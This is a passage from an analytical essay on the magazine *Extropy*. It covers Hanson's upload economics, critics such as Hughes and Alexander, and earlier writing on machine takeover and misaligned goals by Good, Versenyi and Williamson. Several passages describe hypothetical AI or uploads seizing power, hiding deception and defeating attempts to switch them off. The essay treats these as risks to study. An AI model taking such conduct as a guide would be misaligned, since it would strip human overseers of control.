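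"Lilliputian Uploads" also gives a reason for uploads to have bodies. Hanson thought uploading repelled many people because its advocates described bodiless software in arbitrary virtual worlds. He argued that there would still be physical work to do, which human brains are good at, and that a million slower minds might often be worth more than one extremely fast one. He pictured small cities with real plants, wooden houses and churches. This future is more familiar than Moravec's, in which human minds shed their simulated bodies to keep up with AIs. It may not last, because Hanson conceded that a taste for the familiar could not withstand overwhelming economic pressure, and two years later he described such pressure.

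### Hanson's policy advice

Hanson advised his readers to stop depending on their wages. He suggested that they spread their wealth across mutual funds, property and other assets, and look for ways to sell fractions of their future earnings. Those who could not do this, he said, should save more. He gave the same advice for a future in which AI came before uploads.

He wanted governments to allow uploading and copying. Wages would fall, but total wealth would rise, so almost everyone could be made better off. People who owned shares in firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. If voters insisted on action, he preferred a tax on uploads and copies, paid out to those who lost income, over a ban. He noted that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if wealth was measured per copy.

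Hanson also argued against delaying uploading and suggested speeding up research on it. He thought a ban in one country would only move the work to another. Computers would keep improving during a long delay, so the first uploads would be fast and cheap to copy from the start. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. A later transition would also be more sudden, with more risk of military and social instability. This argument assumes that a society would gain nothing else from the delay, but it could use the time to spread ownership of shares, for example, which Hanson's own plan requires.

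### What the critics said

Hanson later developed the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which "em" is short for a brain emulation, or upload. One critic, a reviewer at Econlib, accepted the technology for the sake of argument but thought the reasoning lacked rigour.

Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, admired the book but expected AI to come first. He pointed out that engineers rarely wait to understand the biology before building something, as with aeroplanes that don't flap their wings, and that projects to simulate even a tiny worm were struggling. AI has since advanced much faster than uploading, and Hanson's first premise now looks wrong. If it is wrong, nobody needs uploads to do the work, and there is no reason to expect the future workforce to have human motives. But the copying rule still applies to any software that can do a job, so wages for that job will fall towards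 the cost of running another copy.

Alexander also thought employers would alter uploads, with permanent stimulants or direct control of their sense of reward, until little about them was human. Hanson had raised a similar possibility in 1994, mentioning drugs and torture as ways to change an upload's values, though he suspected that ordinary human variety would make such methods unnecessary. But if altered workers were more productive, the competition he described would favour them.

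The bioethicist James Hughes objected on political grounds, calling Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). The two argued about it by email, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as Hanson and Hughes (2006). Hughes doubted that the gains would reach people living on a few dollars a day, and he wanted a guaranteed basic income. Hanson replied that his model allowed for either concentrated or widespread ownership. He said he was not a libertarian and that economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first. He also asked who would count as poor. A family of a million copies might be rich as a whole but poor per head, while an unemployed human would have far more money than any one copy but would cost far more to keep alive.

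That is a fair question about whom to help, but Hughes was right about ownership. Hanson's claim that most people would gain depends on their holding a similar mix of assets, including shares in the lenders. Yet he also says that most wealth before the transition consists of people's ability to work, which uploads would make nearly worthless. Selling future wages would protect only those who sold early, because buyers would pay very little once they saw uploads coming.

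Hughes also wanted to limit copying, arguing that people who do not yet exist have no right to be created. Hanson thought that creating lives worth living was good, so preventing vast numbers of them would be a real loss. His better argument was that regulation would be hard to enforce. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the legal wage is $100. A business with 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year if it obeyed the law. If the owner secretly staffed it with copies of himself, it would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times their free-market level.

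Hughes replied that surveillance was getting cheaper, and he and Hanson agreed that controls would need some form of global governance. Hanson accepted that strict limits on copying, if they held, would keep wages up and prevent most of the selection he had predicted. Inspectors would have the best chance of enforcing such limits while computers able to run an upload were still few and large, before they became cheap enough to start the population explosion Hanson described.

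## Did anyone in the magazine treat AI as a danger?

Moravec and Hanson both described displacement in *Extropy*, and both accepted it. Hanson also answered the fear of takeover, in which machines or uploads seize power or property by force. Neither discussed misaligned goals, which differ from what a machine's makers intended and lead it to do harm. Other writers had raised all three worries before Hanson's article came out in 1994.

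### Warnings already in print

The fear that machines will replace people is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in "Darwin among the Machines" that machines would outgrow people and replace them as Earth's dominant beings, and he recommended giving machines up. Takeover by machines was a familiar theme by 1921, when the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* killed every human but one.

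In 1966, C. Maxwell Cade described a quieter route to machine rule. A government that withheld information from a superhuman machine would get worse advice, but telling it everything would in effect hand it control of the country. Any nation that withheld information would fall behind one that did not, so Cade expected a single machine dictatorship to govern the whole Earth eventually. Vinge's later argument against built-in rules has the same form, since whoever takes precautions is at a disadvantage against competitors who don't.

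Fiction also supplied an early example of misaligned goals. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm. They do this by interfering in every part of life, and they lobotomise anyone who resists.

I. J. Good, whose "intelligence explosion" Vinge borrowed, wrote in 1959 that a superintelligent machine would need goals friendly to people. In 1970 he added that switching off the power might not work, because the machine would outwit whoever tried. He concluded that its makers should concentrate on its motives. He also described how such a machine might devote itself to something pointless, and he proposed an association to study the problem.

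The philosopher Laszlo Versenyi argued in 1974 that the motives would be hard to get right. A rule against harming people, like the one Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, works only if the robot knows what harms people in every situation. Its makers would need exact knowledge of all human purposes, present and future. Versenyi thought the only other safe design was a robot with the same materials, structure and psychology as a human, which would be much less useful.

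Vinge, who doubted that anyone could confine a superhuman machine, linked the Extropians directly to this literature. Hanson thanked him, Moravec, More and Nick Szabo, among others, for comments on drafts of "If Uploads Come First", the article in which Hanson dealt with takeover.

### Displacement, accepted

In *Mind Children*, Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but argued that people might have to hurry to develop them anyway, because a more capable civilisation could better survive other threats. More, the magazine's editor, reviewed the book in no. 2, so he knew of the argument almost from the start. In the later "Pigs in Cyberspace", Moravec no longer justified the risk as protection from other threats. He expected competition to turn human minds into something else, and was content with that.

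Hanson told readers who might not want to change that they should get used to the idea of their descendants holding a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth and "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". A shrinking share can still mean more wealth. For example, if total wealth grew a hundredfold while the human share fell from 100 to 5 per cent, people would own five times as much as before.

But political influence depends on a group's share of the total. Hanson noted that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes once people could copy themselves, and that large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature. He did not take the question further. If each copy had a vote, uploads could tax away human property through ordinary legislation, and if copies had no vote, most of the workforce would have no say in the laws it lived under. In Hanson's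 scenario, people who no longer earn much live on what they own, so they need the law to keep protecting their property after they become a small minority.

### Hanson on revolt

Near the end of his article, Hanson considered whether uploads might take over, refusing to repay their loans and seizing other people's capital. He answered that today's children might also take over one day and refuse to repay their student loans or support the old, or that short people might revolt tonight and kill all the tall people.

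Most societies, he argued, contain many groups that could seize power if their members coordinated, but they rarely do. Short people, for example, know that if they kill the tall tonight, the blond may be next, and nobody can say where the killing would end. They also live among tall people and have close friends who are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under another group's government, and slaves.

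Hanson's remedy was to integrate uploads as fully as possible, so that they lived and worked among ordinary people and lent and sold through the same institutions. He advised against banishing them to space, the seas or "the attic" to avoid shocking people. He thought it especially unwise to tax them very heavily or treat them as property. In the large-scale crime he described in most detail, the victims were uploads. A thief who stole one copy of a person could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. A society that allowed this would create the kind of segregated class he thought most likely to rebel.

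Hanson gave no formula, but his reasoning amounts to a comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability *p*. Winning is worth *T* to the rebels, losing costs them *C*, and continued peace is worth *V*. Revolt pays only if

*pT* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *V*.

If *T* is 100, *C* is 50 and *V* is 20, all invented values, the rebels need more than a 47 per cent chance of winning. Integration makes revolt less attractive by raising *V*, since rebels would lose friends, customers and the courts that protect their own savings. It also lowers *p*, their chance of winning, because people with different jobs, families and loyalties find it hard to conspire.

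Integration protects people less than Hanson suggested, even among humans. The Rwandan genocide began in April 1994, a month after the date on his article. Hutu and Tutsi lived in the same villages, spoke the same language and often married one another, but an organised leadership still persuaded or forced many people to kill their neighbours. Bosnia, at war since 1992, had also been a mixed society.

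Uploads might find it easier to organise than short people, who have little in common except their height. Hanson expected huge families of copies who shared one person's memories up to the moment of copying. Some of these families would be very loyal, he wrote, though others might fight constantly. He also pointed out that people often detect deception from unconscious signs in a face, and that uploads might control their faces more deliberately. Hanson noted that a recently backed-up soldier need not fear death, but he treated this as just another form of cheaper labour, with no clear effect on the balance between attack and defence. A backed-up rebel would also have less to lose, unless the winners could find and destroy the backups.

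The fear of being next is a stronger deterrent when many groups have similar strength, because each then has a reason to uphold rules that protect all of them. If AIs or uploads were roughly equal in power, robbing humans might weaken the property law they all relied on. But powerful groups can apply such rules only to themselves. European settlers in North America strictly enforced property rights among themselves while taking the land of the people already living there.

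If one mind became strong enough to be sure of winning, *p* would be close to 1, and what it would lose in a defeat would have almost no effect on the calculation. Peace would then last only if that mind valued it more than everything it could gain by force, or did not want to take what belonged to others, and Hanson's argument ensures neither.

### The footnote on AI

Hanson advised against treating uploads as slaves, and he added, in one sentence in a footnote, that a similar argument applies to "A.I.s capable of wanting to revolt".

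He had better grounds for optimism about uploads than about AIs. An upload begins with a person's affections, habits and fears, so it is close to Versenyi's safe robot, which was built just like a person. Friendship with tall people restrains short people because people care about their friends. An AI designed from scratch might have no such feelings. It might not fear punishment or want company, and it might value trade only while it needed something from people.

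The footnote also leaves out machines that do harm without rebelling. Elsewhere in the article, Hanson imagined "loyal" human-level AIs that would serve their owners like slaves, and the footnote adds AIs that might turn against their owners. Williamson's machines fit neither group. They never rebel, and in their own terms they are perfectly loyal, because they are following their orders to guard people from harm. Integration would make such machines more dangerous by giving them access to more homes and businesses. Treating them fairly would not help, since ill-treatment does not cause the harm. Only changing their goals would solve the problem, as Good had argued 24 years earlier.

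Hanson's premise explains some of this neglect. He was writing about a world in which AI had proved too hard to build, and he said it was particularly difficult to see past the arrival of AI. The omission matters little in that world, but it is more serious now that AI has arrived before mind uploading.

### Nanarchy, and other likely places

Hanson and Moravec wrote the magazine's fullest accounts of a world run by more capable minds. They did not discuss misaligned goals, but other articles in *Extropy* may have. This comparison draws on individual articles, not complete issues. For most of the run, the evidence is the list of titles in Reboil's contents, which doesn't show what each article argued.

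Judging by its title, the most promising item is the forum on "nanarchy" in no. 12, with contributions from Hanson, Szabo, Drexler, Hal Finney and someone listed as Dinkelacker. Mark Miller, a computer scientist who also took part in the 1995 forecasts, coined the word. *Nanotechnology Glossary N* (2008) defines it as automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots "without any human control". The idea apparently appeared in the magazine by no. 11, since an AI-generated abstract of that issue describes autonomous non-human agents that would enforce a ban on aggression to prevent military instability during rapid expansion.

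Nanarchy would make the problem of misaligned goals acute. Its attraction is that no politician or general could turn the police to their own purposes, but for the same reason nobody could correct a mistake in the rules. The machines would have to recognise aggression in circumstances their makers had not foreseen, and Versenyi thought no one could supply the knowledge this requires. The text of the forum would have to be checked to see whether any of the five contributors said so.

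The two-part interview with Miller in nos. 10 and 11, Charles Platt's "Two Questions for Extropians" in no. 13, and More's reply to Platt in the same issue may also contain warnings. More's review of *Mind Children* might too, because the book presented intelligent machines as a threat.

### Did optimism discourage warnings?

More set out the magazine's attitude to bad news in "Dynamic Optimism", published in no. 8. In *Re: Extropian Optimism* (November 1996), he told a member of the email list to read the essay before asking what the idea meant. *Dynamický optimismus* (More 1998), a Czech translation apparently made from the original, defines dynamic optimism as a positive, empowering and rational attitude to individual and collective possibilities.

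A revised version survives because Dan Fabulich (1997), in *Re: Help! Leisure or Extro-Holocaust?*, reposted it for a discouraged newcomer. More begins with the student protesters he knew at Oxford, who he thought had made opposition itself a way of life. He also criticizes people he calls foolish optimists, who assume that everything will work out without effort on their part. His own kind of optimist keeps a "selective focus" on opportunities and enjoyable things. He writes that this "does not mean avoiding warning signals", and that an optimist uses reason to assess a situation apart from any wishes about it.

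In principle, then, More left room for warnings about AI, particularly those that came with a proposed response, but other parts of his essay would have made them less welcome. He wrote that optimists consider the downside only as far as it helps them move ahead. They mention a negative event only to help others or find a solution, and they seek out people who support rather than discourage them. Someone who had found a serious danger but no remedy would have had little encouragement to raise it, even though others might then have found a remedy.

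More's evidence also came from a different kind of risk. He relied on the psychologist Martin Seligman's studies of success in work, education and sport. Among newly hired insurance salespeople, for example, optimists sold 8 per cent more than pessimists in their first year and 31 per cent more in their second. A salesperson who expects success keeps trying after each refusal, and a refusal does very little harm. The study therefore shows the value of persistence where failure is minor and people can try again, but it is no guide to dangers where the first failure might leave no chance of another attempt.

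Krieger's word "disasterbation" was mocking, but it applied only to idle fantasies that ignored a catastrophe's likelihood or its remedies. Vinge's 1993 essay doesn't fit that definition, because he considered both. But mockery can also discourage people who discuss catastrophes seriously, because they don't want to be mocked too.

More drew the same distinction when he talked about the environment. He told the *Observer* (1995) that eco-activists often deliberately exaggerated visions of doom for their own purposes. But he said that people who planned to live a very long time needed to worry about environmental problems, and he proposed privatising the air as a solution.

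Extropians did discuss some technological catastrophes. *Lexicon of Terms*, a web copy of a transhumanist glossary, has an entry for "grey goo", Drexler's scenario in which self-copying nanomachines run out of control and consume the living world. It describes this as one of the main risks of humanity's complete destruction. Another entry refers to a 1993 essay by Nick Szabo, a regular contributor to *Extropy*, about nanomachines or engineered organisms that governments or terrorists might use to sterilise people. Extropians were evidently willing to warn about technology, but AI may have received fewer warnings because many of them regarded more intelligent minds as their own future selves.

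### From the email list to the Singularity Institute

Tabarrok found AI debates on the Extropians email list from 1996, but the list's first years are not public, so these debates do not show that it was ahead of the magazine in the early 1990s. In August 1996, More wrote in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that no archive existed for the first five years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. More suggested that people could add their own best posts if anyone they quoted consented, but he thought most would find this too much trouble.

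The public record of the list therefore starts just as the printed magazine ends. Hanson's acknowledgements give some evidence of the earlier period, since he says many of the discussions behind his article took place on the list. The later years are hard to study because there is so much material. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* makes about 256,000 messages searchable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the email list's best-known members, was eight when *Extropy* began and about seventeen when its last printed issue appeared. Deku-shrub promised articles featuring him. Yudkowsky could have written one of the items in no. 16 for which Reboil gives no individual author, but Deku-shrub may have confused the magazine with the email list.

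In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to bring superintelligence about sooner. He also started SL4, an email list for people already at ease with ideas such as the singularity. *Lexicon of Terms* dates his phrase "Friendly AI" to the same year. The phrase describes an AI that can plan and act independently in the real world, works within roughly human moral assumptions, and makes decisions that benefit people and do not harm them. Hanson had asked how society should treat minds that might rebel, whereas Yudkowsky was asking, as Good had in 1959, how to build a mind that would want what is good for people.

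Other transhumanists were also moving away from the magazine's confidence and towards preventing extinction. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, another participant in the Extropians' discussions, published a survey of threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, which he called existential risks. They included a badly programmed superintelligence and an upload that improves its own mind, pulls far ahead of everyone else and takes over the world. Hanson's comparison with short people doesn't apply to that upload, because it would need no fellow conspirators and would have no reason to fear being the next target.

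Yudkowsky's view had hardened by 2025, when he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to developing superhuman AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he had recently debated the possible futures of AI online with More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg. All four were prominent on the email list around the turn of the century.
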